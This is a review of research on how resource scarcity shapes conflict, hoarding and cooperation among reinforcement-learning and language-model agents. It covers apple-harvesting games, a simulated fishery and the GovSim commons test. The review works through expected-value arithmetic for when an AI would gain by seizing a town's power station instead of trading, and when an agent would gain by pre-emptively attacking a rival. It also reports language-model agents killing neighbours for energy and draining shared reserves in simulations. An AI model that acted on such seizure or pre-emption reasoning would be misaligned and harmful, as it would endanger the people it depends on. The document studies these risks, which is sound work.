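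They can, however, fire a "time-out beam" five squares wide, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Firing the beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, and it takes time that the agent could spend collecting apples. An agent that learns to use it has therefore learned an instrumental strategy, since the beam is useful only if removing a rival leads to more apples later.

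An agent's own reward is a poor guide to what is happening in the group, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 if every agent collects the same number.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. It is about 500 if they spread the harvest evenly over the game, and lower if they take most of the apples early.
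- Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out.

A single agent on a small map learned an almost optimal policy and did not exhaust its apples. This fits Clark's analysis, since a lone agent benefits from everything it leaves unharvested.

Twelve agents on a large open map went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 games, they moved almost at random and picked the apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. The agents found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it.

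As the agents became better at finding apples, they began to pick them faster than the apples could grow back. By around the 1,100th game, they were stripping the map bare halfway through the game. As a result, at the lowest point they collected fewer than half as many apples per game as they had when acting at random.

The recovery began around game 1,500. Agents discovered that when apples were very scarce, they could use the beam to stop a rival from taking one. They then learned to fire even as apples became more and more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the end of the game.

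The beam let the apples recover by reducing the number of agents collecting them at any one time, which is n in the lake example. It makes sense that the agents came to use it even when apples were plentiful, because a rival collecting from a full patch also depletes the source of later apples. Even when a regenerating resource is abundant, agents still have a motive to exclude others who could deplete it.

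The agents also used the beam more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different proportions of trained agents that used the beam and trained agents that didn't. Late in training, an agent collected more apples by using the beam, whatever the others did. But the group would have collected the most if only five of the twelve agents had used it.

Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough to protect a shared resource, without bargaining or other advanced abilities. The experiment supports this only if regular attacks count as a solution. Sanctions in Ostrom's communities enforce a rule about how much people may take, whereas the beam enforced no such rule, and an agent could fire it at a rival that had taken very little.

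### Walls and territories

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to guard a territory, staying in a smaller part of the map than the others and collecting more apples. It generally avoided depleting its own apples, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the map. So the same learning algorithm produced restraint in the agent that could exclude its rivals and overharvesting in those that could not. People have divided up shared resources in similar ways, for instance in lobster fisheries and laboratory games.

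Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and varied how easy it was to defend a territory. They used three maps with the same arrangement of apples. The first had four walled regions with one entrance each, the second added two more entrances to each region, and the third had no walls. Rewards were more unequal on the first map, because an agent that learned early how to guard an entrance could keep most of that region's apples to itself for a long time. On the other two maps, learning early gave no lasting advantage.

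A fourth map also had single entrances, but the apples in one region were closer together, so they grew back faster. The other agents never caught up with the early leader on this map, although they eventually did on the ordinary single-entrance map.

This is the closest the experiments come to testing whether faster regrowth makes control more valuable, and the result is in the expected direction. The evidence is limited because the region with faster regrowth also had more closely packed apples, which are quicker to collect, and because the comparison involves only two maps.

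### Changing how fast the resource returns

The apple game has become a standard test of cooperation between learning agents. For example, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses a version with seven agents and six patches of apples. But researchers need to vary the regrowth rate to find out how it affects restraint.

*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) varies how fast water is replenished in a simulated water plant. Four agents each control a valve, which supplies 0.025 units of water per step when open. The plant starts with 0.5 units and gains a fixed amount per step, set at one of seven levels from 0.1 down to 0.03. The game ends if the water runs out. Agents receive a reward for the water they supply and a smaller one for what their neighbours supply.

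At the fastest rate, the plant refills as quickly as four open valves can drain it, so no agent needs to hold back. At the slowest, each valve has to stay closed about 70% of the time. Pretorius and colleagues trained agents with seven algorithms. As expected, the agents held back less when the plant refilled quickly. But with three of the algorithms, they held back much less at the slowest rate than at the second-slowest, 0.042.

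They conclude that these agents found restraint hard to learn under extreme scarcity. One possible reason is that the agents had less time to learn it in each game. If all four agents open and close their valves at random, the water lasts about 60 steps at a regrowth rate of 0.042 but only 25 at 0.03. Slow regrowth can therefore make restraint more necessary and harder to discover.

Unlike fish and apples, the water in the experiment returns at the same rate however much is in the plant, so saving some does not produce more. The agents have a reason to hold back only because running out ends the game.

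Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, used a simulated fishery in which growth does depend on the remaining stock. They calculated how large the natural stock must be to survive if all N fishers always fish as hard as they can. With each fisher's maximum effort set at 1, it must exceed

e^r N / (2(e^r − 1)).

A stock with a growth rate (r) of 1 needs 0.79 units per fisher. A slower-growing stock with r at 0.25 needs 2.26, and a faster-growing one with r at 2 needs only 0.58. Fast regrowth can therefore make up for a small stock, but not at 0.5 units per fisher or less, because the fleet then catches everything in a single step and leaves nothing to grow back.

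A stock that survives maximum effort may still be in poor condition. If it is only just above the threshold, constant fishing keeps it so low that catches are small. The fishers cannot destroy such a resource, but they would all be better off if they fished less.

In their experiments, Danassis and colleagues kept r at 1 and varied the natural stock from 0.2 to 1.2 times the threshold. They tested groups of 2 to 64 learning agents, each of which could see only its own previous effort and earnings. Groups of 32 or 64 avoided depletion only when the stock was large enough to survive maximum effort anyway.

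All the agents then saw the same repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers and learned to use it to take turns. In one group of four, for example, two agents fished on some numbers and the other two on the rest. In a group of two with three numbers, both agents rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover. Across all the settings, the signal raised total earnings by an average of 258%. The gains were largest where fish were scarce and less than 10% where they were plentiful.

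The signal did not change anyone's rewards, so the agents had failed partly because they could not coordinate. Hardin, by contrast, argued that harvesters deplete a resource because it is in their individual interest. Agents could not exclude one another in either this experiment or Pretorius and colleagues', so both concern harvesting rather than control of the resource.

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, built a much larger version of the apple game, in which resources grow faster at some latitudes than at others. Their agents receive no rewards. They gain energy by eating, reproduce if they keep their energy high enough, and pass on slightly altered neural networks to their offspring. The world never resets, so damage done by one generation can affect later ones. In three of five runs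 the population eventually collapsed.

In the run that Hamon and colleagues examined most closely, two strategies coexisted. Some agents travelled long distances and ate whatever they found. Others stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread, eating only occasionally.

Fifty of the evolved agents were each tested alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine ate more readily when food was scarce than when it was plentiful, the reverse of the sole owner's policy of stopping the harvest when the stock is low. These agents may differ because they evolved in a world where they could move to another patch and others could eat whatever they left. Sparse food also spread slowly in that world, whereas a logistic stock grows fastest in proportion to its size when it is small. Scarcity can therefore encourage or discourage harvesting, depending on how the resource grows and who will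 benefit from the growth.

When Hamon and colleagues let the agents reproduce during the tests, consumption rose as newcomers appeared. The group then slowed down again, and its members spread out and stayed near food without eating it. Competition weakened the agents' restraint but did not eliminate it.

Two papers from 2026 study how incentives could keep a shared resource from collapsing. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* studies a planner that learns how to divide the regrowth from many local pools among their users, without controlling what the users do. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* presents a theoretical model in which agents choose between high and low consumption, and high consumption becomes more rewarding as the resource becomes more plentiful. The agents' incentives when the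 resource is almost gone determine whether it settles at a stable level, swings endlessly between good and bad states, or collapses. A large stock gives no lasting protection in this model because it encourages the consumption that depletes it.

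## Competition for the same resources

A resource that is ample for one agent can become scarce when others arrive. The agents may fight over it and, if it grows back, may also overharvest it.

### How company creates scarcity

*Neural MMO* (2019) describes a game world for training large groups of agents. Each agent starts with 32 units of food and 32 of water and uses one of each per time step. It can get more food by standing on a forest tile and more water by standing beside a pool. A lone agent survives easily, but when there are many agents, there are too few forest tiles for all of them, and they have to explore intelligently to stay alive. They can also take food and water by force, since each point of damage transfers a point of food and water from the victim to the attacker.

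*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) describes an experiment that kept the amount of food at 160 pieces and varied the number of agents. With 230 agents, 227 survived, and they gathered the food without killing one another. With 630, only 490 survived. The agents close to the food rushed towards it, and those further away started killing. The comparison is suggestive, but the food ran out in both versions, so it only compares two degrees of scarcity. The paper also describes killing as rewarded in one passage and slightly penalized in another. If killing was rewarded, agents that could not reach the food had a reason to kill that was unrelated to food.

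Agents that reproduce can use up an abundant supply of resources by themselves. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that copy themselves once they have gathered enough resources. Worlds that started with 128 agents and worlds that started with 8,192 soon had populations of similar size, because the available resources limited both. When twice as many squares started with biomass, which agents need to reproduce, the average peak population rose from 3,786 to 5,353. An AI system could likewise soon use up abundant computing power if it started another copy of itself whenever there was some to spare.

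### POWER when others are playing

In the single-agent theorems, POWER measures how well an optimal agent can expect to do, averaged over many possible goals. With other agents present, the answer also depends on what they do. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, working with Alexander Turner, proposed a definition that takes the other players' behaviour as given. Let σ be a list of strategies, one for each player. Then

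POWER(i, σ) is the average, over player i's possible goals, of the highest payoff i can expect from any action if the others follow σ.

A player's own strategy does not affect its own POWER, which depends on what it could get rather than on what it actually gets.

The main theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, c. In such a game,

POWER(1, σ) + POWER(2, σ) + … + POWER(n, σ) ≥ c,

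and the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof is short. The best payoff available to each player is at least the payoff it actually gets, and the actual payoffs add up to c. The sum of the best payoffs is therefore at least c, and it equals c only if every player is already doing as well as it can.

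In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so c is 0. Each player's only goal is to win, so there is nothing to average.

| Alice plays | Bob plays | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always paper | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always rock | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each move a third of the time | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

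In the first row Bob wins every round, but Alice still has a POWER of 1, because scissors would beat his paper. Bob's POWER is also 1, because Alice always plays rock. When he starts to mix his moves, he takes away her opportunity without gaining any POWER himself. If she then mixes hers as well, they reach the equilibrium, and the sum of their POWER falls to 0.

A large sum therefore doesn't mean that the players are doing well. Their payoffs add up to 0 in every row, and the extra POWER in the first two rows comes from mistakes that an opponent could exploit. These mistakes disappear as players become more skilled. Stavrianos thinks this supports the idea that agents don't fight over resources until they are fairly advanced, because power becomes scarcer as they improve. But the theorem covers only players whose interests are completely opposed. Turner also later added a warning that the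 post treats reward functions as goals, whereas rewards in training shape an AI's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goals.

### A fixed stock does not make a constant sum

The payoffs in a game are utilities, not quantities of a resource, so the theorem does not necessarily apply to a limited resource, even though whatever one player takes, another cannot have. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* points out that an exchange in which resources only change hands can be far from constant-sum in utility. A thief who takes an inhaler to sell for a few dollars may gain very little and do the owner great harm.

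Suppose two players divide 20 litres of fuel. The table shows the sum of their payoffs for three kinds of goal. A player with a linear goal gets a payoff of 1 per litre. The other two kinds of goal are completable, so a player's payoff rises evenly from 0 to 1 until it has the fuel it needs, then stays at 1.

| Division of the fuel | Both have linear goals | Both need ten litres | Both need five litres |
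|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 and 5 | 20 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The game is constant-sum only if the players have linear goals and no fuel is wasted. If they could spill some in a fight, both might end up worse off. When each player needs five litres, either can take up to 15 without leaving the other short. The second player's POWER also stays at its maximum until the first has taken more than 15 litres.

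That last result assumes the second player's goal is known. POWER is an average over the goals a player might have, and if one of those goals is linear, each litre the first player takes lowers the second player's average a little. An agent's POWER can therefore fall even when the agent has everything it needs.

Interests can also be completely opposed when resources are plentiful. If two collectors each care only about owning more paintings than the other, giving both of them a thousand more would not end their competition. The same is true of any agents with goals like this, however large the supply.

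### Unrelated goals in a maze

Most agents' goals are neither identical nor opposed. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) investigate whether two agents with unrelated goals still get in each other's way. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learns the best policy for its reward function while the AI agent moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human agent's policy and let the AI agent learn the best response to it. They use this order because they assume a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do.

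They repeated this for many pairs of random, independent reward functions and calculated each agent's average expected reward from every combination of positions. This is a looser form of POWER, since the human agent's policy is no longer optimal once the AI agent has learned. They then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A negative correlation means positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

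On a grid of nine squares, the correlation was about −0.5. To bring it up to zero, Harris and Suo had to give the agents partly similar goals, with a correlation of about 0.2 between their rewards. The next table shows the results for a maze of 31 squares, where the agents' goals were again unrelated.

| | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
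| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could not share a square, short-sighted agents both did worse standing next to each other, because each blocked some of the other's moves. They therefore had a common interest in keeping apart, and their POWER became less opposed. The POWER of far-sighted agents became more opposed. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI agent's POWER was highest when it could trap the human agent there. Signs of this option appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above 0.9.

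Harris and Suo call the general pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Their experiments support a narrower claim than that name suggests, because they assigned each reward to a combination of both agents' positions, which makes each agent's reward depend on where the other one is. Most unrelated goals don't have this dependence. For example, a chess program's goal doesn't depend on which shelf a warehouse robot visits. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, and the two could pass through each other, neither could have affected the other's prospects, and the correlation would have been exactly zero.

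The maze also contains nothing that agents can use up. The closest thing to a scarce resource is space, in the version where two agents cannot occupy the same square, and the effect in that version depended on how far ahead the agents looked. Harris and Suo say they based their conclusions on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study.

### The Gathering experiments

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied two learning agents that compete for apples in a game called Gathering. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple reappears after a set number of steps. As in the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, agents can fire a beam that removes a rival for a set time but earns no reward, though in Gathering it takes two hits to remove a rival.

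Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed rival stayed out of the game. They measured aggression by dividing the number of times agents fired by the time both agents were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents were highly aggressive where apples reappeared slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less aggressive where apples reappeared quickly or removal was brief. The differences emerged early in training, and when further learning changed how often agents fired, they nearly always fired more.

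A simple model helps explain the pattern. Suppose two agents share the supply of apples equally, and each can collect at most 20 apples per 100 steps. Removing a rival takes ten steps of aiming, during which the attacker collects nothing, and the rival then stays out for 25 steps.

| Apples appearing per 100 steps | Collected per 100 steps with a rival | Collected per 100 steps alone | Gain from removing the rival | Apples missed while aiming |
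|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

With 50 apples per 100 steps, an attack is pointless because the agent is already collecting as fast as it can. Attacking becomes worthwhile when the supply falls to somewhere between 30 and 20 apples. If the rival stayed out for only five steps, the gains would be a fifth as large and attacking would never be worthwhile. Both results match what Leibo and colleagues observed.

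The model also suggests that attacks are most valuable when apples are moderately scarce. When there are almost none, an attacker wins very little, though it also gives up very little. This would not hold for an agent that needed a minimum number of apples to survive, because a single extra apple could decide whether it survives.

### What Gathering shows about scarcity

Leibo and colleagues also asked what kind of game the agents were in. They took peaceful policies, which agents had learned with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive ones, which agents had learned with scarce apples and long removals. They then played these against each other and recorded four average payoffs:

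- R, for each agent when both are peaceful
- P, for each agent when both are aggressive
- T, for an aggressive agent facing a peaceful one
- S, for a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one

The situation is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and agents have at least one of two reasons to be aggressive. One is greed (T > R), where an agent gains by attacking a peaceful rival. The other is fear (P > S), where an agent does better by fighting back than by being a victim. Both reasons apply in a prisoner's dilemma, such as T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Most of the social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Fear played a part because two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had that time alone.

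These payoffs are weak evidence about scarcity in particular, because the peaceful and aggressive policies came from conditions that differed in both apple supply and removal time. The measurements of beam use are better evidence, since Leibo and colleagues varied the two separately. But besides changing the value of an apple, slow regrowth leaves agents idle, and an agent waiting for apples to reappear gives up nothing by firing. Some of the extra aggression might come from this idleness. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving waiting agents another way to earn rewards.

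Removal time also has two effects. Leibo and colleagues describe it as the cost of conflict, but a longer removal harms the victim more and benefits the attacker more. The experiment shows that agents learn to attack when attacking benefits them, but it doesn't show that they attack even when doing so harms them.

The agents in Gathering stop fighting only when apples are abundant, meaning that they appear faster than the agents can pick them up. The same supply would be scarce for an agent that picked faster. Because each apple is worth as much as the last, the agents always gain from having another. The experiment therefore does not test satiation, where an agent has no use for more.

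Changes to the agents also affected how often they fired. More patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) fired more, probably because the apples an attack makes available come later. But when apples were extremely plentiful, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, apparently because the extra experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming.

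Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive because, according to Leibo and colleagues, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In Wolfpack, a hunting game in which cooperation was the harder skill, larger networks led to more cooperation instead. A simple agent may therefore be peaceful only because it has not learned to fight. More capable agents could respond to the same shortage with more violence or more cooperation, depending on which takes more skill.

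### Later experiments

The finding that abundance reduces conflict does not hold in the game of Perolat and colleagues, whose agents kept using the beam when apples were plentiful. The results may differ because apples in Gathering reappear on a timer, so a rival there cannot damage the future supply. Researchers still use Gathering, but often for other purposes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, uses a version with about 120 places where apples grow and a fixed timer of 25 steps, so it does not test the effect of abundance.

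Agents can also respond to scarcity by avoiding one another. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulates prey whose preference for company can evolve, and varies how quickly their food returns. When food returned more slowly, more of the prey evolved to prefer being alone, apparently because foraging alone mattered more than the safety of a group. The evidence is thin because populations often died out, and the results for the richest setting come from only five of 13 runs.

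*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied competition in which no agent can exclude another. Seven small language models repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource with room for one to six of them. If the resource had room for everyone who tried, those who tried gained a point and those who held back lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, a varied group that adapted to experience overloaded the resource more often than a group of simple agents that chose at random. With more room, the adaptive group almost never overloaded it.

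The comparison favours the simple agents, because Johnson programmed them to try to use the resource with a probability equal to the share of agents it could serve. When it had room for two, each simple agent tried two sevenths of the time. The adaptive agents did not know the capacity. Even in the settings Johnson calls abundant, the resource would be scarce if all seven agents had a use for it. Still, the study shows that individual agents can do well while the group does badly. With room for only one, the group overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet some agents won 84.2% of the time. They probably won mainly by holding back, which was the winning choice whenever too many others tried.

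### When trade beats seizure

The agents in Gathering could not buy apples. Writers such as J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser have argued, in different ways, that a capable AI would often gain more by cooperating with others than by taking things from them. Trade can benefit both sides, while a fight uses up resources and may fail. A victim also stops producing, and others who hear about the attack may refuse to deal with the attacker.

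Suppose an AI buys electricity from a town and gains 3 units of value a year by doing so. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, this trade is worth 3/0.05 = 60 in the long run. The AI could instead seize the power station, which holds fuel worth 20. Without the town's engineers, it could get only 2 units a year from running the station, worth 40 in the long run, so a successful seizure would also be worth 60. If there is a 20% chance that seizure fails and leaves the AI with nothing, trying it is worth only 48, and the AI does better to keep trading.

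Now suppose the AI learns to run the station as well as the engineers do, and can get 4 units a year from it because it no longer has to pay them. A successful seizure is then worth 100, so attempting one is better than trade if the chance of success is above 60%. The argument for trade is therefore strongest when the other side has skills the AI lacks and enough strength to resist, but a very capable AI might face people who have neither.

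Scarcity matters here because it changes the value of what an AI could take. If fuel became so scarce that the station's stock was worth 60 instead of 20, seizure would be worth 80 even to an AI that could not do the engineers' work and had a 20% chance of failing. Plundering is most attractive when the value lies in a stock that already exists rather than in what people will go on making.

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), simulated farmers learned to trade apples and bananas at prices that reflected how scarce each fruit was. When bananas became easier or harder to get, the farmers changed the price of apples, which led them to produce more or fewer apples. But the farmers sold only apples they had grown or bought, so the experiment does not show what they would have done if they could steal.

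Trade does not remove the motive to gather resources, because the terms of a deal depend on what each side could do without one. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* discusses John Nash's model of bargaining, in which players first commit to threats and then make demands. Both players can gain from a deal, but their interests are completely opposed when they choose their threats.

Suppose two agents can share ten units of a resource if they reach a deal, and would get two each if they don't. Cooperating gains them six units, and if they split that gain equally, each ends up with five. Now suppose one agent builds up its forces until, without a deal, it would get four units and its rival one. Cooperating now gains them five units, so an equal split of the gain leaves the stronger agent with 6.5 and its rival with 3.5. The stronger agent gets 1.5 more units than before without having to fight. If neither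 agent needed more than three units, the buildup would have gained it nothing it needed.

### Rivals as threats

An agent that has everything it needs may still want to disable a rival that could take those things away. Soares attributed this motive to a superintelligence facing humanity, but it could arise between any agents that can seriously harm one another. It differs from the motive in Gathering, where an attacker wants the apples its rival would have collected.

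Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 every year and has no use for more, but each year there is a chance q that a rival destroys it. With a discount factor of γ, its expected total reward is 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)), compared with 1/(1 − γ) if the rival did not exist. Suppose also that the agent can attack now, and that it will be safe forever if it succeeds and lose everything if it fails. It should attack if its chance of success is higher than (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

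| Yearly chance that the rival destroys the agent | Chance of success needed, γ = 0.9 | Chance of success needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |

The calculation does not depend on how much of the resource there is. A patient agent that faces a 1% risk of destruction each year should accept roughly even odds of being destroyed to eliminate that risk. Although patience makes recoverable losses less important, it makes a permanent threat more important because the agent places more value on the future it could lose.

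Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. A rival that makes the same calculation has a reason to attack first, which raises q and makes attacking it more attractive. Abundance can make being attacked more harmful. In the model of Gathering above, an agent that is out of the game for 25 steps loses five apples when 50 appear per 100 steps, but only a quarter of an apple when two appear. Abundance removes a rival's reason to attack for gain, but because the victim has more to lose, peace still depends on both sides believing that nobody has another reason to attack.

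The calculation leaves out defence, which is often a better option than attack. In *Neural MMO*, agents can live mainly by foraging, but they must at least be able to protect themselves. When resources are abundant, protection may take only a small share of them, as Christiano argued about guarding against humans, but abundance can also help a rival to arm. Whether it makes an attack more or less likely depends on whether a unit of resources used for defence can stop more or less than one unit used for attack.

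A rival can be a threat without being hostile. Li and Dennis point out in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that training can concentrate so much power in one agent that its failure would ruin everyone's results, even in a team with a shared goal. They propose training teams to avoid such concentrations. If no single agent can do the others much harm, q is small, and disabling one of them is not worth the risk.

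## Language-model agents in scarce and plentiful simulations

The agents in Gathering learned to attack because attacking got them more apples. A language model in a similar game was instead trained to predict human text, then to follow instructions and avoid harm, and it usually learns nothing permanent while it plays. Its behavior when food runs short depends on tendencies from that training and on the prompt, the written instructions that describe the game and often set a goal.

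Language models are therefore poor evidence about what an agent would learn from rewards in a world where resources are scarce, but better evidence about the kind of system that companies now use as agents. Their behavior is also easy to misread, since a model might take a resource because it has reasoned that the resource will help or because it is imitating people in stories about famine.

### When demand exceeds regrowth

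*Draining the Energy Commons* provides the cleanest test of supply, because its main experiment changed only how fast a shared energy reserve grew back. Four copies of the same model each managed a household that produced electricity by day and used more at night. The reserve grew logistically, like the fish in the lake, and the households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from it per round. In the prompt, each agent was told to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity. The agents could not communicate.

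The table shows how far the reserve fell below the level at which it grew fastest, averaged over 24 rounds. A score of 0 means it never fell below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Model | Regrowth of up to 13.75 kWh per round | Up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
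| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

At the slowest rate, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. The shortage was small, and they could have covered it by switching off about 15% of the electricity use that the rules let them cut. In the paper's calculations, even self-interested agents preserve the reserve if their discount factor is 0.95 per round, but at 0.90 they drain it about as badly as the models did. The models behaved like impatient agents, although poor planning or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same pattern.

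In another version, the reserve grew back almost as fast as in the most plentiful condition, but the agents needed 16.2 kWh per round, and all three models drained it even further. Supply relative to demand mattered, not the speed of regrowth alone. Asking the models to reason for longer reduced Gemini's score in the scarcest condition from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not help the other two.

The models failed to hold back in a shortage, but the experiment provides less evidence about how they behave when electricity is plentiful. Its rules limited each request to the electricity the household still needed that night, so the plentiful condition could not show whether the models would have hoarded energy from the reserve.

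### GovSim and the models that followed

The best-known test of language models with a regenerating resource is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below five tons. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month, or ten each, indefinitely.

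Most of the 15 models destroyed the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. When a group emptied the lake in the first month, each agent got about 20 tons on average, compared with the 120 it could have had over the year.

This was not simply rational self-interest. If the other four agents each take ten tons, a greedy fifth can take the remaining 60, which equals six months of its normal catch. Doing so is rational only if it expects fewer than six months of fishing to remain, or expects the others to break the agreement first.

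Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight. The models did much better when the prompt included one extra sentence, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes, saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This gave the models a number they would otherwise have had to work out, so the improvement need not mean they had become less greedy.

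Understanding the game may not be enough to preserve a shared resource when some agents have more power than others. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models that reasoned more accurately about a similar game tended to preserve the resource when all the agents were equal. In a version with a dominant agent and misreporting, even models that reasoned accurately often failed to preserve it because of the dominant agent's actions.

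GovSim did not vary how much the lake could support, but Rehm (2026) did in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, using eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings could not cover this. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

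| Lake capacity | Sustainable catch at that capacity | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

A smaller lake makes the same task harder, so these results do not show that scarcity made the agents greedier. The laws the agents proposed are more informative. In the harshest condition, where the lake could eventually feed only four agents, they often proposed laws that would remove members but passed only 3.4% of those laws.

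Rehm also ran the harshest condition with a shared treasury of 100 units. The treasury could have covered the final shortfall of seven units per round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. Proposals to remove members almost disappeared, and all five agents survived in ten of 40 runs. The reserve removed most of the motive to exclude others, much as plentiful apples did in Gathering.

### Attacking others for energy

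In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their simulation follows Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. An agent loses two units of energy when it moves and one when it stays put, gains 50 from each food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also give energy to a neighbour or spend 150 units to create another agent. The prompt explains these rules but doesn't set a goal.

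When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared energy without being told to. To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. The last column shows the results after the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
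|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five. Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates only for this extreme case, so their results do not show whether attacks grow steadily more common as food becomes scarcer. They conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 never attacked in these trials.

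In another experiment, set in a world with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit of 60. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, even though moving uses twice as much energy as staying put. This resembles the difference between a satisficer and an agent for which more is always better. But the prompt set no goal that would determine how much energy was enough, and exploring is not the same as acquiring. A better test would be whether agents kept collecting food after they had no further use for it.

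Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied scarcity more gradually. Sixteen copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed on a small grid, and each agent needed between two and seven units of food per turn, depending on the run. Attacks fell from about 80 at the lowest requirement to 19 at the highest, mostly because agents died sooner. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12% to 9%. Trade peaked at 29 exchanges when agents needed five units, compared with no more than 16 at any other level.

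This is weak evidence, since nearly every level had only one run. Even the easiest level was scarce, because the grid produced at most 24 units of food per turn and 16 agents needed 32. The results therefore compare degrees of shortage and don't show how the agents behave when food is plentiful.

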